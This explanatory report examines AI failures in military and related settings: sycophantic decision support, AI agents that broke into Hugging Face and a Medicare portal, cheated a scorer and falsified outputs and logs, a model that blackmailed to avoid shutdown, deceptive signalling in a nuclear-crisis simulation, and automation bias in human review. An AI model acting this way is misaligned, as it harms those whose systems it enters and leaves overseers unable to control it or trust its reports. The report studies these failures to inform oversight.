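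Newer models show little sign of being less sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models by release date and counted the considerations each gave for and against the user's position. Every model gave more in favour. The first few models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, and sycophancy has risen slightly since 2024, though the rise could be due to chance. Models larger than GPT-5.4-mini may resist pressure better, but size alone does not ensure this, since early research found that larger models tended to be more sycophantic.

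### The same strike option with two different questions

In an article for *Global Policy*, Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law, considers what sycophancy could do on the battlefield. According to *Digital yes-men* (2025), a summary by his institute, the Asser Institute, he worries that an assistant may report that a military objective is clear of civilians when a family has just moved in to shelter from bombing. Armies are already developing such assistants, including the Dutch army's DefGPT.

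Suppose an officer is considering a strike on a fuel store next to a farmhouse. The model has two relevant documents. One is a ten-day-old report from a patrol that found the farmhouse empty, and the other describes drone video from yesterday showing washing on a line outside.

The officer could ask, "Is anyone living in the farmhouse? Give the evidence on both sides." A good answer would be that people have probably moved in since the patrol's visit and that somebody should look again before the strike. Or the officer could write, "The commander wants to strike the store tonight. Confirm that the farmhouse is empty." A sycophantic answer would be that a patrol found the farmhouse empty and that no report confirms civilians there. This answer omits the washing, but a fact-check would find no error because both statements are true.

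A model can also mention the washing but place it so low on a list of considerations that nobody acts on it. *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement* (2026), an article in an Indian military journal, argues that military AI may fail in this way, identifying an unexpected possibility but not giving it priority, and so become the commander's echo chamber. The argument is about what could happen and isn't based on data from a real command.

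How much an answer of "empty" should reassure the commander depends on how often the model gives that answer when people are inside. Suppose half of all such farmhouses are occupied and the model behaves as follows.

| Question | Answers "empty" when the house is empty | Answers "empty" when people are inside | Chance that people are inside after the answer "empty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 15% | 14% (15 ÷ 105) |
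| With the commander's preference | 90% | 60% | 40% (60 ÷ 150) |

The commander reads "empty" in both cases, but the risk to civilians is nearly three times as high in the second. If the staff tested the model with neutral questions, the commander will believe the risk is 14%.

Kwik recommends training officers to avoid language known to trigger agreement. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* recommends that people pass an examination before using decision-support systems in lethal operations. Training officers would help with the leading question about the farmhouse. It would help less if the system had also been given the operation order, because the order contains the commander's preference even if the officer's question is neutral. Kwik also proposes training models on examples that challenge mistaken assumptions and penalising inaccurate agreement, which would cover this case too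 if the examples included documents like the operation order.

Asking the model to explain itself is not a reliable check either. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that language models can invent justifications for their recommendations. These justifications tend to match what the user expects and may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The paper cites research in which such explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. A commander who asks why the model called the farmhouse empty may get a persuasive argument and trust the answer more.

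Sycophancy could be even more dangerous in a crisis between states. In a brief on using AI for military decision advantage, CSET warns that AI systems could feed bad information into decisions and lead to inadvertent escalation. For example, a leader who suspects that an enemy exercise is cover for an attack might ask a model for signs of an attack, receive a long list and strike first. CSET suggests using AI for narrow questions and leaving people to interpret an adversary's intentions. This should also limit sycophancy, because another analyst can check how many tanks are in a photograph, whereas almost any troop movement can support a theory about intentions.

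### GenAI.mil's answer about a boat strike

Military chatbots sometimes give answers that a commander would not want. In December 2025, minutes after GenAI.mil opened, a user reportedly asked it about a hypothetical commander who orders a missile strike on a boat suspected of carrying drugs, then a second strike to kill two survivors clinging to the wreckage. The scenario closely resembled a real attack by US forces that critics had called illegal. According to a screenshot on Reddit, the chatbot called the second order "an unambiguously illegal order that a service member would be required to disobey".

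The evidence for this exchange is thin but not negligible. In *Hegseth’s New Pentagon AI Is Telling Military Personnel His Boat Strike Was Completely Illegal*, Wilkins relays the anonymous post and adds that a military source with access to the chatbot told another outlet, Straight Arrow News, that they had received a similar answer.

The user had posed as the commander, so a model that always sided with its user would have defended the order. The answer is therefore some evidence that such chatbots do not approve everything an officer proposes. But the law clearly forbids killing shipwrecked survivors, and sycophancy matters most when the evidence is mixed, as it was at the farmhouse. The user had also asked whether any of the actions violated Pentagon policy and may have hoped to hear that they did, in which case the correct answer was also the one the user wanted. In a better test, the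 user would claim that military lawyers had approved the second strike and object repeatedly when the chatbot disagreed. Wilkins reports no such follow-up.

### No military decision publicly traced to sycophancy

Nobody appears to have traced a documented military decision to sycophancy. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list it among the failures researchers have observed in experiments. The false report on the Chinese ship is a possible case, because the analyst may have asked a leading question, but nobody has published the question.

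The absence of known cases is only weak evidence that sycophancy has done no harm. To identify sycophancy, investigators would need the exact wording of the question and the documents the model had at the time. They would then have to ask the same model a neutral version of the question many times and see whether the answers changed. Without that comparison, a sycophantic error is hard to distinguish from an ordinary hallucination, and a sycophantic omission may not look like an error.

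### Why a pleased user is unlikely to notice

Batista and Griffiths argue that even a perfectly rational user can be misled if they don't know that the model is selecting evidence to fit what they already believe. They tested this with a game in which people try to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule is that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as that the numbers rise by 2. A chatbot that picks examples to confirm this guess can show them 8-10-12.

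Suppose 1,000 sequences fit the real rule and 10 of them also fit the guess. If the chatbot drew a sequence at random from the 1,000, the sequence would fit the guess 1% of the time. A user who thinks the guess has a 50% chance of being right, and who assumes the chatbot draws at random, should therefore become 99% sure (100 ÷ 101) after seeing 8-10-12. But the chatbot picked that sequence because it fits the guess, and would have shown it whichever rule was true, so the user has become almost certain of a false rule without learning anything.

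In the experiment, 557 people played three rounds with versions of GPT-5.1. Only 5.9% of those who used the unmodified model found the rule, about the same as the 8.4% who used a version instructed to confirm their guesses. In an exploratory comparison, 29.5% of those who saw random even numbers found it. In a planned comparison, 14.1% found it when the chatbot showed them sequences that contradicted their guesses, a smaller advantage over the unmodified model that was barely statistically significant. The unmodified model also increased people's confidence about as much as the deliberately sycophantic versions did.

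A commander who asks a model for evidence that an enemy headquarters is in a certain building is in much the same position. When the model returns five supporting reports, the case is strong if there are no others and weak if the model left out forty-five that point to a different building, but the commander sees the same five reports in both situations.

Users' satisfaction with a model does not show whether it is sycophantic. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss topics such as the four-day working week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Another 198 people used one of the versions to get feedback on their emails. Participants rated the version that put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the unmodified model. In earlier research cited by Batista and Griffiths, people rated sycophantic models as less biased. A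 command that chose between two chatbots by surveying its officers could therefore repeat OpenAI's mistake and pick the one that agrees with them more.

It is less clear how much sycophancy affects people's decisions. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between the versions in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of their final emails. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, even chatbots that the researchers had made more sycophantic did not polarise people's choices. But Naveed and Fain's participants debated the working week, which involves no hidden fact like a family in a farmhouse, and with about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. They did find that people who used the version that put accuracy first were more likely to lose confidence in their opinions than people who used the unmodified model. An officer may dislike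 losing confidence, but it could lead them to check the farmhouse again.

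## AI agents that conceal or misreport what they did

A sycophantic model misleads an officer about the evidence, but an AI agent can also mislead people about its own actions. It searches, opens files and then reports on its work, and the report may be incomplete or false. Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 give some idea of how long an organisation can remain unaware of what its agent did. Neither involved a military system, but OpenAI built and ran the agents itself and kept records of their work, so it was better placed to notice what they did than an armed force that buys a model from someone else.

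### How long OpenAI did not know

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. Agents using these models got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. An internal alert followed on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents.

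Some of OpenAI's staff had known about the agents' unapproved communication for about six weeks when the break-in began. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI writes that around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it was not allowed to. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were communicating in this way, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service, and they took it offline. Tests resumed on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for responding to incidents knew about the message board or understood its significance.

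The other incident took much longer to discover. OpenAI had assigned an internal model to research spending on medicines for skin conditions. Early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), the agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of past agent runs. The company had started this review because of the Hugging Face attack, so without that attack it might not have found the Medicare access.

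| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gained access | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | 20 July (7 to 9 days later) | By 12 August (up to 54 days) |
| OpenAI notified the victim | 20 July (7 to 9 days) | 10 September (83 days) |
| The victim knew of the intrusion | By 16 July, from its own monitoring | 11 September (84 days), from OpenAI's email |
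| The public learned who was responsible | 21 July (8 to 10 days) | 24 September (97 days) |

OpenAI sent its email about Medicare to an address for public tip-offs, and Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not see it until the next day. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

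OpenAI was also wrong in the first notice when it reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. Its later statement, quoted at length in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime. It has found no evidence that the agent opened anyone's medical records. OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On 6 October it conceded to Australian lawmakers that it had handled the incident badly, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

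### Unreported conduct and concealed conduct

Suppose a military AI agent must find out how many people live near a target. It opens a hospital file it has no permission to read, finds the correct number, 20, and reports it to an officer. If the agent does not mention the file, its conduct is unreported, but anyone who reads the log can discover it. If it also changes the log to show a query to the population register, its conduct is concealed even from someone who reads the log. The number is correct in both cases, so checking it would not reveal that the agent had broken its rules.

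On present evidence, the Medicare access went unreported, but the agent did not conceal it. OpenAI found the access by reviewing its own records, so the agent had evidently left a usable trace that nobody had looked at until then.

The Hugging Face case did involve attempts at concealment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents quickly found how to produce answers to the hacking test without solving its problems, then spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate to the automatic scorer. The most common reason agents joined the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could disguise the cheating. More than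 7% of the transcripts contained outputs an agent had deliberately falsified.

That figure is not the share of agents that lied to people. The falsified outputs the investigators saw were trials that a reader would easily notice, and the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". In one of the most serious exceptions, an agent submitted a malicious software change with a misleading description. Agents also altered some logs, but the investigators did not see them succeed in altering the transcripts. Concealment is therefore unlikely to explain why OpenAI was unaware for a week. Forlini attributes this to inadequate monitoring, and the alerts in June and July support that explanation.

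The agents' aim would matter less to an operator if the methods had worked. Organisations use automatic scorers because people do not have time to read every transcript, so a false record that produces a wrong score will usually mislead whoever relies on that score.

The investigation by METR and Redwood covered only the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July, using data OpenAI provided, and did not assess the company's safeguards. METR has since called for fuller independent inquiries into such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would establish whether an agent took active steps to deceive people and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour.

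### How training can reward a false report

In reinforcement learning, the score is usually based only on evidence that the task is finished, such as a passed check or a convincing report, so a model can get a high score without finishing the task. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a robotic arm trained on ratings from people who watched through a camera as it tried to grasp objects. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp.

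The incentive is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent cannot finish a task and scores 0 if it admits this. If it claims success, it scores 1 when the checker believes the claim and loses k points when the checker catches it, which happens with probability q. The average score for a false claim is

(1 − q) − k·q

This is above zero whenever q is less than 1 ÷ (1 + k). If a false claim that the checker catches scores the same as an honest failure (k = 0), the agent gains on average by lying unless the checker catches every lie. With a penalty of 1 point, it gains if the checker catches fewer than half of its lies, and with a penalty of 4 points, fewer than a fifth. But any checker makes mistakes, so a heavy penalty will sometimes fall on a true report.

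Training can also make false reports harder to find. Suppose an agent makes 20 false reports per 100 tasks, 10 clumsy and 10 convincing, and the checker catches only the clumsy ones. After training, the agent makes 1 clumsy false report and 15 convincing ones per 100 tasks. The developer sees false reports fall from 10 to 1, but the true number has only fallen from 20 to 16.

A model can do all of this without planning to deceive anyone. The arm had no concept of a camera. Language models can represent such things, however, and some of their false reports contradict their own written reasoning. CNAS cites OpenAI tests in which GPT-5, given conversations typical of real use, sometimes fabricated citations and claimed to have done things it had not done. Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally changed the tests for a piece of code so that the model appeared to have succeeded.

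An agent's incentive to misreport what it did is greatest when it cannot do the task honestly. OpenAI traces the agents' first unapproved message to a training task in May that depended on a file they could not reach. Forlini reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board in July came from the hardest 22%. Some of these may have been impossible, and OpenAI had given the agents a lot of time to work on them. A military agent is in a similar position if it must get a number from a population register that is offline, especially if its training never rewarded it for reporting that the register did not respond.

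### What counts as finishing a task

Cheating also distorts measurements of what a model can do. METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR put the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at anywhere from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

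Such a large difference is possible because cheating tends to be concentrated in the hardest tasks. The success rates below are invented.

| Time a skilled person needs | Honest successes | Honest successes plus cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 70% | 75% |
| 16 hours | 45% | 60% |
| 64 hours | 20% | 55% |

If only honest successes count, the model's success rate falls to 50% on tasks of about 12 hours. If cheating also counts as success, the rate is still above 50% on the longest task, so the horizon is longer than that task and its estimate depends on how the testers extend the curve. METR did not consider its June figures robust, and it regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. The two figures are therefore better evidence that the model cheated often on long tasks than of how capable it is.

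An armed force that judges an agent by the number of tasks it completes may be counting tasks on which the agent cheated. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) reports that METR found cheating in at least one in six of leading models' successes on its hardest tasks. If that rate applied to an agent that reported 60 completed tasks, the agent would have cheated on at least 10 of them, and the list of completed tasks would not show which ones.

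Developers sometimes act on such findings before releasing a model. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reports only that a version of Astra had failed its safety evaluations. Neither account mentions the model misreporting its actions. An agent can exceed its authority and still accurately report what it did, so the decision is evidence about obedience more than about honesty.

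### Signals and actions in a simulated nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied models that announced one thing and did another. Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

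Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal of what it intended to do and a private action, from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The rules allowed the signal and the action to differ, and the model had to explain in writing any gap between its prediction and its own action. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the simulation replaced an action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

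The models' signals matched their actions about 70% of the time, with rates of 72–75% for Claude and GPT-5.2 but only 50% for Gemini. Claude's signals matched its actions 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but once the crisis approached nuclear use, 60–70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Its opponents still rated it "highly credible" 51% of the time and "not credible" only 8% of the time.

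A mismatch between a model's announcement and the outcome did not always mean a hidden attack. In one game, GPT-5.2 bluffed by announcing a serious escalation and then doing much less. On the next turn, it announced a large nuclear campaign and chose exactly that, but the accident rule turned the campaign into all-out nuclear war. Payne treats this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for restraint, but the model had not chosen all-out war. An observer who compared only the announcement with the outcome would have wrongly counted this turn as deception.

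### Deceiving an enemy and deceiving one's own side

Commanders have always tried to mislead their enemies, so a model that announces restraint before it attacks may be doing what its side wants. In Payne's game, the models wrote down their reasoning, and the person running the simulation could read what they were planning. When Claude misled its opponent by going further than it had signaled, its own side could read its explanation that its territorial position was catastrophic.

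The study therefore gives little evidence that these models would lie to their own commanders. To test that, a researcher could give each side a president who sees only the model's reports, and have the model issue orders through software that records them. The researcher would count how often the reports differed from the recorded orders. The president could forbid nuclear weapons in half the games, since a model has more reason to hide an order that breaks a rule.

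The result still matters to operators for two reasons. First, an agent skilled at misleading an enemy could use that skill to mislead anyone. CNAS notes that military work requires secrecy and deception in authorised situations, and that developers must keep this behaviour from spreading to unauthorised ones. Second, Claude's opponents learned to trust it from its conduct in minor matters. An officer who finds all of an agent's routine reports accurate has learned little about what it will report when an important task is going badly.

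### Staged tests and real incidents

CNAS argues in its March paper that misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what its operators intended, differs from ordinary unreliability. Improving an unreliable system makes it safer, but improving a targeting system that has learned the wrong objective may only make it better at hitting the wrong targets. Such a system can also pass its tests if the wrong objective happens to produce the right behaviour during testing. CNAS expects misalignment to be a worse problem in war, where conditions change quickly and enemies try to disrupt AI systems.

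Much of the evidence comes from staged tests, and critics doubt that it applies to actual use. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, models with access to a fictional company's email discovered that an executive was having an affair, and many blackmailed him to avoid being shut down. Critics say a model in actual use would rarely encounter such a convenient set of clues. CNAS calls this criticism reasonable and accepts that misbehaviour has so far been more severe in experiments than in actual use. It also acknowledges that there has been little research on whether military settings make misbehaviour more or less likely. Most tests, including Payne's, used commercial models as sold, whereas a military may retrain a model, restrict its permissions and have people approve its actions.

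Staged tests can also make models look better than they are, because a model may behave better when it suspects a test. In some evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated that it might be in a test more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for the previous version. The model misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed the parts of it associated with this suspicion. An unrealistic test can therefore exaggerate the danger by tempting the model to misbehave, or understate it because the model recognizes the test, and it is not known which effect is larger overall.

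The incidents of 2026 weaken the objection that agents misbehave only when researchers set them up to do so. The Medicare task was an ordinary search for statistics, and nobody had planted a temptation in it. The Hugging Face attack is somewhat weaker evidence, because the agents were taking a hacking test and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards. In both cases, the main or only model was an internal one without the protections of a public product, so the incidents do not show how often a released model would do the same.

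The two incidents are also stronger evidence that agents exceed their authority than that they lie about it. The findings on GPT-5 are more relevant to false reports to users, because they come from conversations like those of real users, although the model is now old. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That judgement depends on how often agents misbehave and how soon somebody notices. In the two incidents, even the developer took between a week and nearly two months to notice.

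Neither of the two CNAS publications describes a military AI agent that deceived its operators. The false report on the Chinese ship is not a clear case, because the chatbot was apparently wrong about the cargo rather than its own work. But such a case might never become public. In CNAS's July article, Greenblatt points out that companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders than incidents that stay within their own systems. A military would have even less reason to publish an incident on a secret network. It also may not know about one unless it has gone back through its agents' logs, as OpenAI did in August.

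## Why operators did not notice the faults

OpenAI had the records it needed to find the Medicare access sooner, and in most of the eight cases somebody could have seen that something was wrong.

| Case and type of evidence | What failed | Warning sign | Who could have seen it | What stopped them | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 (official inquiries) | Broad classification rules, a dead transponder, a false track | Tests before the war had shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for missiles | The Army and its contractor | The Army neither fixed the problem nor trained crews for it | Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft |
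| Air Force target recognition, 2021 (test) | Accuracy of about 25% with a new sensor | Apparently none in the program's stated confidence | Testers who knew the true answers | Nothing; they found the fault | The test |
| Minab, 2026 (unnamed officials, UN mission) | An outdated database entry | An analyst's note of 2019; the school's website | Target reviewers | An unlinked tool, haste, confidence in the entry | The strike |
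| Chinese ship, 2026 (unnamed officials) | A chatbot misidentified the cargo | The original intelligence apparently did not support the report | Anyone who compared the two | The report looked like any other | Officials checked shortly before the boarding |
| Lavender, 2023–24 (unnamed officers; disputed) | Civilians marked as militants | A sample with 10% errors | Commanders and the training team | Commanders accepted the rate | Officers spoke to journalists |
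| Decoys, poisoned data, hidden instructions (mostly tests) | Software misread objects or obeyed planted text | Often none in the output | People with other sensors, the documents or the logs | The output looked ordinary | Research and satellite photographs |
| GPT-4o, 2025 (developer's account) | The model flattered its users | Expert testers felt it was slightly off | OpenAI's managers | Good scores and user ratings | Users' reactions after release |
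| OpenAI's agents, 2026 (developer and outside investigators) | Agents broke into other organisations' systems | Staff saw an unapproved message board in May | Staff and leaders at OpenAI | Alerts went unconnected and logs unread | Hugging Face's monitoring, then OpenAI's reviews |

### Five kinds of ignorance

Sometimes a fault gives the operator no signal. If search software fails to recognise a bomber covered in tyres, the analyst gets no alert, and studying the screen longer would not help. Someone has to check the output against evidence from outside the system, as the Air Force's testers did when they compared the program's labels with the true ones.

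A warning sign can also exist without appearing on the screen or page that the operator sees. Engineers could have looked up how broad Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were, but the crew saw only the symbol. The analyst knew a chatbot had identified the Chinese ship's cargo, but the finished report apparently didn't mention the chatbot.

In several cases, someone knew about the problem, but the information did not reach the people who needed it. The 2019 note about Minab stayed in a separate tool. Some of OpenAI's staff knew about the message board for about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not.

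People may also have a signal available but lack the time to examine it or a reason to doubt what they already believe. The Patriot crew had about a minute. The reviewers at Minab had days, but they had more than 1,000 targets to review and were highly confident that the site was military.

Finally, the system's own report can be false. OpenAI's agents falsified outputs to make their cheating look legitimate to an automatic scorer. Anyone who relied on the score would have been misled, however carefully they checked it. To detect the cheating, they would have needed a record that the agents could not alter.

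Several kinds of ignorance can combine in one case. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the Minab strike resulted from an accumulation of small decisions rather than one catastrophic one (*Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026). Linking the analyst's tool to the target database would have prevented the loss of the note but not the haste. Ignorance explains only part of the Lavender case, because the officers said the commanders knew the error rate and accepted it.

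In at least four cases (Patriot, Minab, Lavender and OpenAI's agents), somebody knew of the fault or a weakness behind it before the worst harm occurred. These cases probably overstate how often that happens, because a note or a test report gives investigators something to find. Warnings are also easier to notice once the harm has occurred. The analyst's note was one of many, and a reviewer in 2026 would have had to know which one mattered.

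### What counts as automation bias

Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants. It can lead a person to act on the machine's wrong advice, as the Patriot crew did, which is called an error of commission. It can also lead a person not to act because the machine gave no alert, which is called an error of omission. If officials are right that staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, Minab was partly an error of omission.

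An operator can follow wrong advice without being biased. Suppose a program identifies aircraft correctly 95% of the time and an operator working alone does so 80% of the time. An operator who always follows the program will be wrong 5% of the time. Each mistake will look like blind trust afterwards, but the operator would have made four times as many without the program. Reliance becomes bias if the operator overlooks evidence that should change the answer, or thinks the program is more reliable than it is.

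### The experiment in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They practised on five pictures and learned after each one whether they were right. They then completed ten test rounds, in which part of the aircraft was obscured and they had 7 or 10 seconds to decide.

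After each answer, participants usually received a recommendation from an adviser, which the researchers described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Participants could then keep or change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right and whether to describe the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer in an estimated 20% of rounds, those with somewhat more in 25%, and those with the most in 16%. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know nothing about AI tend to distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot judge it better.

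The evidence for this is weaker than the size of the sample suggests. The rates count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so 25% is not necessarily worse than 16%. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on an index of AI background that ran to about 0.9, so the estimate for the most knowledgeable depends on relatively few people. The participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, when guessing would give 2.5, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser.

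### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. Of the 529 cadets they invited, 236 completed it in May 2025. They compared these cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
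| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong (easier rounds, adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was still in training | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4–12.1% for the cadets and 15.0–21.3% for the public, do not overlap. The cadets also considered how well the adviser had been tested, which the public barely did.

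Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference but say they cannot prove it. Knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who made these mistakes once the analysis controlled for group, which makes it less likely that lessons about AI explain the difference. The cadets may have been better at recognising the aircraft. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that soldiers are especially prone to automation bias.

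The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure is harder to trust because the study counts anyone who did not switch answers as rejecting the advice. The number of rounds it reports also matches all the easier rounds with AI advice, not just those in which the AI disagreed, so the 45% seems to include many people who were right from the start.

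### What a survey cannot show about combat

The cadets in the survey each identified ten pictures on a computer, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. They took a median of 12 minutes, so the survey could not measure how attention changes after hours of quiet on a Patriot crew. Participants also worked alone, without a superior demanding more targets or standing instructions to trust the machine.

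The advice in the survey was wrong about half the time, whereas an operator may work for months with an aid that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, so the survey may understate the problem. But errors could also be rarer in combat, because a real crew has more training than a cadet and may have colleagues who can object.

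The design could not detect errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. It therefore provides no evidence about the kind of mistake officials describe at Minab.

### Is a human in the loop a safeguard?

Militaries often answer concerns about AI by promising to keep a human in the loop, meaning a person must approve what the system proposes. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) argues that this creates a false sense of security. Human control can even increase the danger. For example, when a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the control stick because the computer sets the angle more reliably than they can. The pilot watches the launch and remains responsible.

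Whether a reviewer helps depends on how many of the system's errors they catch and how many of its correct answers they overrule. Suppose a program labels 1,000 aircraft as friendly or hostile and gets 950 right. A reviewer catches half of the 50 errors but wrongly reverses 4% of the correct labels, or 38. There are now 63 errors (25 + 38) instead of 50, so the review has made the labels less accurate. If a is the program's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects and r the share of correct labels that the reviewer reverses, review reduces the number of errors only if

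(1 − a) · c > a · r

A more accurate program is harder for a reviewer to improve on. But a commander may reasonably accept more errors in total if the reviewer prevents the worst ones. For example, a reviewer who can only cancel strikes might stop 25 attacks on civilians but also cancel 38 strikes on military targets.

In the Tornado, Minab, Chinese ship and Lavender cases, a person approved the system's output or acted on it. A later reviewer stopped the operation in time only in the ship case. These cases show that a human decision is not enough by itself to catch a system's errors. They cannot be used to estimate how often review works, because errors that reviewers correct rarely make the news.

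Removing the AI would not be enough either. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups Minab with two earlier American strikes. The first hit a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 and killed at least 42 people. The second killed ten civilians in 2021 after US forces misidentified them.

### Four conditions for catching errors

A reviewer needs information from outside the system under review, enough time to use it, the authority to refuse, and feedback on past errors. Some research supports the need for independent information. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs against automation bias prompt users to verify the output independently. The other three needs rest more on reasoning and the cases.

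| Case | Independent information | Time | Authority to refuse | Feedback on past errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot (Tornado) | Very little; the crew was isolated | About a minute | Yes | Little; training consisted largely of drills |
| Air Force test | Yes, the true answers | No known shortage | Not reported | Yes, from the test itself |
| Minab | It existed, but no review used it to correct the entry | Days for more than 1,000 targets | Yes, formally | Known database faults remained |
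| Chinese ship | Yes, once officials checked the original intelligence | Barely enough | Yes | Not known |
| Lavender | Reportedly only the target's voice | Reportedly 20 seconds | Yes, but under pressure for targets | One early sample |
| Decoys and hidden instructions | Other sensors or the original documents, if anyone checks | Short when there are many files | Usually | None unless someone discovers the attack |
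| GPT-4o | Yes, the expert testers' impressions | Not reported | Managers had it; testers could only advise | Fast, but only after release |
| OpenAI's agents | Yes, the logs and alerts | Too many runs to read | Staff could have stopped the tests | Early alerts did not lead to a full inquiry |

Independent information best separates the cases where people noticed the faults from those where they did not. Reviewers had and used it in the Air Force test and the ship case. But it was also available at Minab and at OpenAI, so someone must also have a reason and the time to look at it.

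In nearly every failure, operators formally had the authority to refuse, but that authority is less useful when refusing makes their job harder. A former senior military official told Defense One that in every conflict, commanders use up their prepared target list after about two weeks and then demand more targets. An officer who then rejects a doubtful target must find another one. The Lavender officers described the same pressure.

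Sources disagree about how much time the Lavender officers had for each decision. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2024 Washington Post article, write that the early reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect". They attribute the approvals to the level of confidence that commanders had accepted. If they are right, more time would have changed little unless commanders had also set a stricter standard.

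Reviewers may never learn what happened at a target. Suppose a reviewer approves 200 targets, two of them wrongly, and investigators later establish the truth about one target in ten. There is an 81% chance (0.9²) that the reviewer hears of neither mistake and concludes that the method works.

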